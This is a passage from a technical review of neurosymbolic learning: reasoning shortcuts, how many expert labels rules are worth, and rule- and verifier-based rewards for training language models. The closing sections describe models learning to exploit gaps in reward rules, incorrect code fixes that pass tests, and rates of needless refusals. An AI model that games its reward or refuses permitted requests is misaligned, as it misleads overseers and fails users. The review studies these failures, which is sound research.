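A nearly complete rule set can still fail to guarantee that a model learns the right concepts. Yang, Wei and colleagues measure the completeness of a rule set by how many combinations of concepts a label excludes on average. Under the rule "A or B", a fair label excludes three of the four combinations and an unfair label excludes one. If 8.6% of sentences are unfair, the average is 2.83, close to the maximum of 3. But they prove, in a theorem that Marconato and colleagues review, that an unrestricted model can have perfect final labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts whenever the average is below the maximum. The average is high here only because most sentences are fair, and a fair label already determines both concepts.

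If counting finds no wrong reading that fits the labels, a model trained with an exact probabilistic method such as semantic loss has the right concepts once it fits the labels perfectly. This holds even though a network can spread its probability over several readings, because such a blend fits the labels perfectly only if every reading in it does. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, examples that fully determine their concepts, and concepts that fully determine the label. It does not hold for some fuzzy losses, under which a blend can score well even when no single wrong reading would.

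The best-known condition for a finite amount of data comes from Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It covers tasks where one network processes k inputs, such as images of digits, and a rule combines the results. The rule is unambiguous in the required sense if (c, c, …, c) and (d, d, …, d) lead to different labels whenever c and d differ. Addition meets this condition, since 4 + 4 and 9 + 9, for example, have different sums. "Exactly one" does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give the answer "no".

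For rules that pass, once the network's error on final labels is small, its error on single inputs is at most proportional to the k-th root of that error, where k is the number of inputs per example. Suppose a network misreads 10% of all images by taking 4s for 9s. With two independent images per example, it misreads both 1% of the time, and the rule is then certain to give a wrong answer. A 1% error on final labels is therefore compatible with a 10% error of this kind on single inputs, but not a much larger one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, guaranteeing half the error on single inputs takes 4 times as many examples when k is 2 and 16 times as many when k is 4.

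Tao, Huang and colleagues, in *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, use a different kind of evidence, the position in which a symbol tends to appear. Their example is a collection of correct equations of the form "x and y = z" in handwritten 0s and 1s. The digits xyz can be 000, 010, 100 or 111. If these are equally common, 3/7 of the 0s are in the third position, but only 1/5 of the 1s are. A network can learn from unlabeled equations how often each shape comes third, and the shape that does so more often is 0.

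The general test uses a matrix of these frequencies, with one row per symbol. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the frequencies determine the labels. The equations for "exactly one" (000, 011, 101 and 110) fail this test because 0s and 1s are equally common in all three positions. This guarantee applies to a network trained to match the frequencies, but a network trained only to make the equations correct could read every symbol as 0, since "0 and 0 = 0" is a correct equation.

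### Checking a rule set before training

A developer can search for wrong readings before training by giving a logic solver the rules and the intended reading. The solver then looks for any other reading that satisfies the rules. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use this method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative reading proves that a shortcut exists, and checking it is quick. Proving that there is none is as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a logical formula has no solution, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all rule sets. Counting the shortcuts is even harder, and finding the smallest set of additional labels that removes them is NP-hard.

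Checking whether any two values, such as 1 and 2, can be swapped without breaking the rules can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks these rules, but the rules are still ambiguous because 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all satisfy them.

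Their result on expert labels is more encouraging. To rule out k wrong readings using questions with r possible answers each, the expert must answer at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up. That number is enough in favorable cases, but in the worst case the expert has to answer one question for every output on which the readings disagree.

For example, suppose four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, once each. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight readings satisfy these rules. If the expert says that the first image is a 0, the last must be a 3, and only the order of the middle two is unknown. A second answer determines that order. Two answers match the lower bound, since log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2. The contract rule is also a favorable case, because log₃ 27 = 3. However, choosing the best questions requires a list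 of the readings, and that list can be extremely long.

Takemura and colleagues tested eight benchmark tasks. The table gives the number of wrong readings, first without restrictions and then when each output must have a different value. The last column gives the number of outputs whose correct value the program had to add to rule out every wrong reading when outputs could share values.

| Task | Outputs | Wrong readings | Wrong readings, different values | Values added |
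|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (colored shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

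On the digit tasks, one or two values were enough. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the program added the correct value of every output, so the rules saved no labels. The results in the last four rows are probably too pessimistic, because the test used only two to eight invented examples per task and a full training set would exclude more readings. The search took about half a second at most, but it stopped after 10,000 readings.

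Xu criticizes another part of this work, the test of whether the wrong readings differ from one another only by a consistent renaming of values. The definition assumes that all outputs share one set of values, but the rendered objects have separate sets for color, shape, material and size. When Xu forced them into one set, renaming failed to explain 91% of the pairs of readings. With a separate renaming for each output, it explained all of them. This problem does not affect the search for alternative readings.

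### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" does not constrain examples where P is false. A model can therefore satisfy it everywhere by always denying P, which is known as empty or vacuous satisfaction. In the earlier example from *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, a network satisfied a rule for recognizing 6s as rotated 9s by never answering 9. The training set had no labels for 6s, so the rule was the only source of information about them, and it provided none once the network stopped answering 9 for rotated images.

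The original contract constraint, (A ∨ B) → unfair, has the same weakness. It allows a sentence to be unfair for some reason other than A or B, even when every sentence is labeled fair or unfair. The earlier count of 27 readings assumed the stronger "if and only if".

A few confirmed cases of A would expose such a model, as would a requirement that it find A in about 2% of sentences. Posterior regularization can enforce this kind of constraint on averages. *Differentiable Logic Programming* reports that tying each network output to a single logical statement greatly reduced empty satisfaction compared with earlier methods. That can steer training towards a better reading, but the rule still permits the bad one. Language models trained only to be logically consistent can meet that requirement in a similarly empty way, as a later section discusses.

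### Missing rules and wrong rules

A model may learn the wrong concepts because there are too few rules or because some rules are false, and the two problems have different remedies. The solver-based check distinguishes them by first testing the intended reading against every rule. If the intended reading breaks a rule, that rule is wrong (or the expert has misstated the intended reading). If it satisfies every rule but other readings do too, there are too few rules.

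The rule "unfair if and only if A or B" is wrong for the real contract collection, because at least 608 unfair sentences there contain neither concept. A model that follows the rule must predict A or B for each of those sentences. It must also predict that B is absent from any change clause that a lawyer labels fair, for example because the company must give reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave.

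More final labels make this worse, since each one teaches the model another false concept. Expert labels on the concepts reveal the problem, because no reading can agree with both the expert and a wrong rule. If a rule is only missing, the same labels narrow the possible readings towards one. In the lawyer's case, marking a fair sentence as a case of B would immediately contradict the wrong rule.

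Some systems learn the rules along with the concepts, and both can then be wrong but still give the correct labels. Marconato and colleagues note that there can be far more of these joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. Labeling the concepts may then make the concepts accurate but leave the rules wrong.

### Concept labels, extra tasks and prototypes

The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label some of the concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts in tests on digit arithmetic and two kinds of artificial images, but not on the driving task. A flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and still get the others wrong. Image and language models could supply concept labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models make mistakes even on basic concepts. The evidence they cite is from 2025, so current models may do better.

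Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. In the arithmetic example, the two sums allowed 60 readings. Adding labels for whether the first digit is larger than the second reduces these to 15, and adding the product instead reduces them to 4. Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and product leave only the correct reading, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither. Adding both the comparison and the product leaves only the correct reading.

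For contracts, the lawyers used two grades of unfairness, which the learning task merged. These grades are close to a second task. Suppose sentences with only B get the milder grade and all sentences with A get the harsher one. Keeping the grades separate then reduces the 27 readings to 4 without any concept labels, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether sentences with A also contain B.

Prototypes make a few concept labels more useful. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) have a network map each input to a point. The average position of the labeled examples of a concept is its prototype, and the probability that a new input has that concept falls with the squared distance to the prototype. Each correction from the rules then depends on the input's similarity to the prototypes as well as on logic. In their example, the rules link four animals to broader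 classes, such as dogs to mammals, and the input is a picture of a dog. An ordinary network gets a correction of about the same size for dog, cat, duck and shark. With prototypes, the correction is about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.0005 for shark, whose prototype is much farther from the picture.

With one labeled example per concept, prototypes raised the average F1 for concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25% to 94% on a task with colored shapes. The baseline was DeepProbLog, a standard system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The method works best when the examples of each concept form a separate cluster, as handwritten digits tend to. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant gains on the driving task, but Marconato and colleagues say prototypes do not remove every shortcut there.

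No remedy in the overview fully succeeded on the driving task, and more than half of the combinations of remedy and task were untested. Methods such as reconstructing the input or encouraging varied outputs need no extra labels but are less reliable. Adding a rule can also help, such as one stating that red and green lights never appear together, but someone has to know which rule is missing.

### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

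If some ambiguity is unavoidable, the model's probabilities should at least reflect it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) aims for equal probability across all readings that the data cannot distinguish. Under the rule "A or B", the model would assign an unfair sentence a probability of 1/3 each for "A only", "B only" and "both", so A and B would each have a probability of 2/3.

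A network with independent outputs cannot represent this. If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 2/3, "neither" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the rule excludes it. The network can reduce that to zero only by giving at least one of the two concepts a probability of 1, which causes the overconfidence described earlier.

BEARS, a method from 2024, replaces the single network with several, usually five to ten, and rewards them for learning different readings of the concepts. Averaging their outputs gives high uncertainty where they disagree. In the driving task, one network might treat pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while all of them agree on green lights. NeSyDM, a newer method, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. For the unfair sentence, it could choose A with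 a probability of 2/3, then choose B with a probability of 1/2 if A is present and with certainty if it is not. A alone, B alone and both together would then each have a probability of 1/3. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy, and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Neither method removes a shortcut, but the uncertainty shows which concepts an expert should label first. In experiments with BEARS, choosing concepts this way required fewer expert labels than using the uncertainty of an ordinary network, which is often confident about concepts it gets wrong. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same wrong interpretation.

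## How many expert labels a rule set is worth

An expert can spend an hour writing rules or labeling examples, so it helps to know how many labels a set of rules can replace. A developer can estimate this in advance by calculating how much uncertainty the rules remove, or measure it by training models on more and more expert labels until one performs as well as a model trained with the rules. The number of labels that model needed is called the crossover point.

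### Counting the answers that remain

In the legal task described earlier, a contract sentence has nine possible labels: eight types of unfair clause and "none". If all nine were equally likely, an expert label would supply log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. A rule that narrows the label to termination, change or content removal leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The rule therefore supplies 1.58 bits, half as much as an expert label.

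He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, built a measure called PABI on this idea. If there are C ways to label all the examples and the rules leave C′ of them open, then

PABI = √(1 − ln C′ / ln C)

PABI is 0 if the rules exclude nothing and 1 if they leave a single labeling. If a rule leaves three of nine answers for each of N sentences, C is 9^N and C′ is 3^N, so PABI is √0.5 = 0.71 for any N. The contract constraint allows five of eight combinations, so its PABI is 0.48. The formula has a square root because learning-theory bounds on prediction error contain one, and it doesn't affect which of two rule sets ranks higher.

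A rule that is sometimes wrong makes some labelings less likely without excluding them. For such a rule, PABI replaces ln C′ with the entropy of the labelings' probabilities, which puts coverage and accuracy on one scale. With two balanced classes, a rule that covers every example and is right 80% of the time scores 0.53, and a rule that covers half of the examples and is right 90% of the time scores 0.52. A rule that is never wrong needs to cover only 28% of the examples to score 0.53.

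Hangfeng He and colleagues tested PABI on finding 18 types of names in text. A model had correct labels for about 31,000 words and imperfect information about another 274,000, such as labels that were partly missing, partly wrong or too coarse. Its F1 was 38% with no information about the second group and 61% with all the correct labels. PABI's predictions of how much of this gap each kind of information would close had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual results. However, most of the imperfect information was damaged labels rather than rules. The main test included only one written rule, about which tags can follow each other, and always combined it with partial labels.

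Unbalanced classes are another weakness. In one case PABI was 0.90 but the model closed only 70% of the gap, which He and colleagues attribute to 88% of the words having the same label. In the contracts, 91.4% of sentences are fair, so a label on a random sentence supplies at most 0.68 bits on average, far below the 3.17 bits possible with balanced classes.

### Dividing the credit among rules

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, used them to divide a gain in accuracy among pieces of knowledge. They trained a network on 100 labeled MNIST digits and the remaining unlabeled training images, with a semantic loss for each of three pieces of knowledge:

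- each image shows exactly one digit
- whether the digit in a given image is between 0 and 3
- whether it is between 0 and 6

Accuracy was 83.7% with none of these pieces of knowledge and 97.8% with all three. The one-digit rule added 3.5 points alone but 0.4 when added to the other two. The Shapley value of a piece of knowledge is its average gain over every order in which the pieces could be added. The published accuracies give values of 1.7, 4.4 and 8.0 points, which add up to the total gain of about 14. When 10% of the answers about the range 0 to 6 were wrong, that piece's value fell from 8.0 to 6.7.

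The results also show that counting bits doesn't fully measure how much a piece of information is worth. Knowing whether a digit is between 0 and 3 removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty on average, and knowing whether it is between 0 and 6 removes only 0.88, but the second received almost twice the credit. This may be because it separates 4 from 9, which look alike. Both are also closer to coarse labels than to rules, since someone has to answer the question for every image, and the only real rule in the set was worth the least.

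An exact calculation requires training a model for every combination of rules, or 8 models for three rules and over a million for twenty. Yang and Ren reduce the number by sampling orders of the rules at random. The method still needs labeled test data, so it is more useful for deciding which existing rules to keep than for deciding whether to write any.

### The cost of repeated mistakes

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, estimate how many expert labels a set of cheap labels is worth. They multiply the number of cheap labels by an exchange rate, which is the share of an expert label's information that each cheap label carries. For balanced classes with evenly spread errors, this rate is the square of PABI. A rule that is right 80% of the time on two balanced classes has a rate of 0.28, so 1,000 of its labels would be worth about 280 expert labels, but only if its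 errors are independent.

Instead of rules, they tested labels from a vision-language model, which matches images with text. The model judged whether images of lymph-node tissue showed cancer and was right 72.8% of the time. According to the formula, 50,000 labels of that accuracy should be worth about 7,800 expert labels, but their actual value was much lower. A classifier trained on them and 10 expert labels performed better than one trained on 50 expert labels alone but worse than one trained on 100. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.844, compared with 0.832 for 50 expert labels and 0.868 for 100.

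When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's errors with random ones at the same rate, the classifier's AUC was 0.946, higher than with 1,000 expert labels. Random errors largely cancel out, but the model makes the same mistake on every similar image, so the classifier learns it. A rule about "sole discretion" also repeats its mistakes.

These repeated mistakes leave an error δ that more cheap labels can't remove. If the avoidable error of a classifier trained on n expert labels is α/n^β, it catches up when

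n = (α/δ)^(1/β)

With β = 0.5, halving δ quadruples the crossover point. In the experiments, the crossover point was about 100 expert labels for tissue images, 20 to 50 for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond that point, adding the model's labels made the results worse. With 5,000 expert labels, adding 50,000 of the model's labels lowered the AUC on tissue images from 0.970 to 0.874. Xu and colleagues recommend adding a model's labels only if a classifier trained on the expert labels scores worse on validation data than the model does. This advice was right in 39 of 42 conditions.

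### From 80,000 labels to 50

In early measurements, small sets of rules were worth thousands of hand labels. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) applied the voting pipeline to classifiers at Google. For a topic classifier, a developer wrote ten labeling functions and ran them on 684,000 unlabeled items. Training an equally good classifier by hand labeling took about 80,000 labels. For a product classifier, which used eight labeling functions and 6.5 million items, the equivalent was about 12,000 hand labels.

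These numbers are high partly because positive items were rare, making up 0.86% and 1.48% of the test data. If the hand-labeled sets had the same mix, they contained only about 690 and 180 positive examples. The end models were also logistic regressions, which usually need more labels than a pretrained language model does.

The labeling functions also drew on Google's existing models and its Knowledge Graph. When Bach and colleagues kept only the pattern-based rules, F1 was 14% and 37% lower than that of classifiers trained on the hand-labeled development sets, which contained 11,000 and 14,000 labels. The developers also used those labels when writing the rules and tuning the classifiers. The figure of 12,000 for products is puzzling because the classifier trained on 14,000 development labels did worse than the one trained with all the labeling functions.

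In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that academic work depended on expert labels too. Methods that appeared to learn only from rules also relied on correctly labeled validation sets to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Across eight standard datasets, these validation sets had between 178 and 12,000 examples. A model trained directly on the validation labels beat every rule-based method in almost all cases. Without those labels, the rule-based methods did about as well as merging the rules' votes, or worse.

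They then reduced the number of labels. With 10 to 20 per class, ordinary training usually caught up with COSINE, one of the best rule-based methods. COSINE was ahead with fewer than five per class. On OntoNotes, the task with 18 types of names, ordinary training needed 400 labeled sentences to catch up.

### Harder tasks

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) summarize that finding as showing that 50 labels are enough, but argue that the datasets were too easy. They repeated the comparison on six of the old tasks and found crossover points below 200 labels on four. They then assembled a harder benchmark, BoxWRENCH.

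Ordinary training needed more than 1,000 labels to match rule-based training on Banking77, which sorts questions to a bank into 77 kinds, and on Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. For Claude9, the nine-class task on unfair contract terms built from the same 50 contracts as before, a law graduate student wrote the rules from 24 labeled sentences. Even with all 200 available labels, ordinary training did not match the results from those rules.

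The table compares training on expert labels alone with training first on the rules' labels and then on the same expert labels. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for Claude9, where they are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Task | Expert labels | Expert labels only | Rules, then expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| Banking77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
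| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Claude9 | 12 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting labels in total rather than per class. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels are only about 13 per class, within the range Zhu and colleagues found. The benefit of rules can also be small even when the crossover point is high. On Amazon31, the rules were still ahead with 1,451 labels, but by less than a point.

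The gain on Claude9 is large but appears only in macro-F1. With 200 labels, accuracy was about 91% with or without the rules, which is no better than calling every sentence fair. Only about 17 of 200 random sentences are unfair, or about two of each type, and the rules help by finding more examples of these rare types. Zhang and colleagues labeled random samples. A lawyer could instead search for suspicious sentences and label only those, which might lower the crossover point considerably.

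Rules can also be easier to adapt than labels. When Google widened its product category to include accessories, the old negative labels became unusable, and one developer replaced them with eight labeling functions. Zhang and colleagues reused English rules for voice assistant requests by translating Chinese and Japanese requests into English. They added no new rules, and in both languages it took more than 1,000 expert labels to match the model trained with the rules.

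### Better rules

The crossover point also depends on the quality of the rules. ChemProt, one of the older tasks, is to identify how a chemical and a protein mentioned in a text are related. Zhang and colleagues revised its keyword rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. They put spaces around some keywords, because a rule for "not" also fired on "notable", and removed inaccurate rules such as one for "induce". They also made seven rules account for the distance between the chemical and the protein.

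Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but accuracy on the covered examples rose from 55% to 63%. The crossover point for F1 rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600. Accuracy improved less, and with 803 labels the revised rules added only half a point. When two learning curves are this close, a slight improvement in the rules can move the crossover point a long way.

### Adding expert labels afterwards

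Continued fine-tuning trains a model on the rules' labels first and the expert labels second. Zhu and colleagues found that more complicated methods barely improved on it, even with five expert labels per class. The table gives their results in percent, as Zhang and colleagues list them. Under "rules", the expert labels were used only for validation.

| Task | Labels per class | Expert labels only | Rules | Rules, then expert labels |
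|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 5 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| AG News | 50 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Yelp | 5 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Yelp | 50 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| TREC | 5 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| TREC | 50 | 93.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| ChemProt | 5 | 42.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| ChemProt | 50 | 72.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 |

Thirty expert labels, five per class, raised accuracy on TREC, the question-type task, from 64% to 84%. With 50 per class, the rules raised accuracy by a point or less on three of these tasks and lowered it by four points on Yelp. That loss is much smaller than the harm from mixing both kinds of labels in the medical images, possibly because the expert labels come last and can correct what the model learned from the rules, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

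These comparisons also use "crossover point" differently. At Google, it was the number of hand labels needed to train a classifier that matched the rule-trained one. In BoxWRENCH, the model trained on rules can also use every expert label available to the model it is compared with, so the crossover point will tend to be higher.

### Uncounted labels and hours

The crossover points in BoxWRENCH don't count the labeled examples used to write the rules. The rule writers for Banking77 used a development set of 250 labeled examples. With their rules and another 250 labels for fine-tuning, accuracy was 75.2%, the same as with 500 expert labels and no rules. Using the same 250 labels for both rule writing and fine-tuning would probably keep most of the rules' advantage, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. For Claude9, counting the 24 extra labels makes little difference.

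The time spent writing rules is also missing. An expert who labels one sentence a minute can label 480 in an eight-hour day, so a rule set that takes a day to write needs a crossover point above 480 to save time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent, and Bach and colleagues say only that the ten topic rules took a short time to write.

The end models in BoxWRENCH were RoBERTa and similar models, which are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o label 250 examples per task directly. It did poorly on Claude9 and ChemProt but well on Amazon31, possibly because the reviews were in its training data. GPT-4o also wrote rules for Claude9, and they were right on 15% of the sentences they covered. The law student's rules were right on 91%, although labeling every sentence fair would be about as accurate. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o,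 so these results are weak evidence about whether rules would still save labels today.

### Do rules help most when labels are scarcest?

On TREC, rules helped more when labels were scarcer, as one would expect. Adding them gained 21 points with five labels per class and one point with 50. On Claude9, the gain instead grew with the number of labels, from 4 points with 12 labels to 24 with 200. Twelve random Claude9 sentences include about one unfair sentence, so fine-tuning on them probably teaches the model little except to answer "fair".

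*Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis, 2026) tested this directly. The networks classified land cover in images that record over 100 wavelengths per pixel. The rule was that the network's representation of an example should be closer to the prototype of its own class than to any other prototype. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, in percentage points, averaged over four scenes.

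| Labels per class | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rule | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Overall, the rule helped at every label-set size, but the gain did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. Protopapadakis and colleagues fitted a trend for each of the 32 combinations of network and test region. The gain was larger with fewer labels in 22 of them, but the trend was not statistically significant for any network. The scene mattered more than the number of labels. The rule always helped on images of Botswana but hurt at six of the seven sizes on images of the Salinas Valley.

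The prototype rule also depends on the labels, because the prototypes start as averages of labeled examples. With two examples per class, these averages can be inaccurate, so a shortage of labels weakens the rule as well as the classifier. A rule that an expert writes from general knowledge doesn't depend on the labels, so its value could still rise as they become scarcer.

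## Rules that score the outputs of language models

The rules discussed so far label existing text. If a rule about "sole discretion" is wrong on 10% of the contract sentences it covers, its error rate stays at 10% because the contracts don't change. But when a rule scores text that a language model writes, training changes the text. The model learns to write whatever raises the score, including replies that score well only because of a gap in the rule.

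In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and a verifier (a program or another model) gives each reply a numerical reward. Training then makes high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely.

A common version, GRPO, compares replies to the same prompt. If one of four replies earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the first reply is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the four rewards, and the results determine how strongly training makes each reply more or less likely.

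### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to train a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. The usual approach is to have people rank replies, but their preferences can differ from what the developers want. For example, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Fixing such a problem often means collecting new rankings, whereas developers can edit a rule.

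The method works as follows:

1. A language model, the grader, reads a reply and estimates the probability that each of several yes-or-no propositions is true, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply is judgmental".
2. Rules rank the combinations. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a refusal without judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable.
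3. Another model writes four replies of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts.
4. A program fits a small function that gives higher-ranked replies higher rewards.

The function is a weighted sum, added to a score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a rank, and there are 18 to 23 of them, depending on the type of request. For every pair of replies with different ranks, the loss is

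max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

If the better reply has a total of 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the better reply's total is at least 1 higher. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The researchers labeled only 518 replies by hand, marking which propositions were true, and used them to tune the grader's instructions. Their marks are expert judgements rather than expert labels because a model wrote the replies. The table gives the results in percent, as judged by team members who did not know which model wrote each reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

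| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rule-trained model had a higher F1 than the model trained on human rankings only because it made fewer needless refusals. The model trained on human rankings was the safest, and a developer who considers one unsafe reply much worse than one needless refusal might prefer it. When Mu and colleagues also cut the human safety data to 518 replies, the model trained on it did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and needless refusals. Every version also used a helpfulness score based on human rankings, which are not included in the 518 judgements.

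The method needs a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions with 93.6% accuracy, but a model trained with about 0.5% as much compute reached only 74.8%.

### Programs that check answers

In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often provide the reward by comparing a final answer with a reference answer, running the model's code against tests, or checking a formal proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors that such verifiers make and how those errors affect training.

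Programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because the reference is "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program might do. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

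A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of defects, including vacuously true statements and statements that nobody could prove.

When there is no reference answer, a reward can also come from how consistent a model's answers are with each other or from a debate between models. Later sections discuss both methods.

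### Rubrics

No program can check most medical advice or legal explanations. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge whether a reply meets each one. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a criterion describes something undesirable, the reply earns its weight by avoiding it.

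Suppose a user asks whether an online platform may close their account. A lawyer's rubric gives 5 points for identifying the termination clause, 3 for explaining whether the company must give notice, and 2 for suggesting a next step. A reply that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7.

This rubric is a partial rule set, since many different replies can earn full marks. One of them might cover all three points but also include an invented right to a refund. The lawyer could add a criterion about invented rights, but listing every possible mistake is much harder than listing what a good reply should contain.

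### When the errors are random

Verifiers for all these kinds of work make mistakes, and a simple model describes their effect. Let ρ+ be the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong answer (the false-positive rate) and ρ− the probability that it rejects a right one (the false-negative rate). If the reward is either 0 or 1, right answers earn 1 − ρ− on average and wrong answers earn ρ+. The difference is

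(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Training compares replies with each other, so the useful signal is the difference between the average reward for right answers and the average reward for wrong ones. If a rule rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.3, so the signal is 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect rule. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones and training makes the model worse. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the signal equals the edge of a voting rule, which is its accuracy minus its error rate.

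Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates and measured what share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Useful signal | Problems solved |
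|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever the signal was clearly positive and collapsed when it was slightly negative. With a signal of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive signal eventually leads to the same accuracy and noise only slows training, but these runs were too short to confirm that.

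The theory also holds only for training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but many developers use such a penalty to keep training stable. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with the penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the training signal and the model settles closer to its starting point. They estimate the two error rates and correct the training signal for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code. Estimating the rates requires some examples with known answers.

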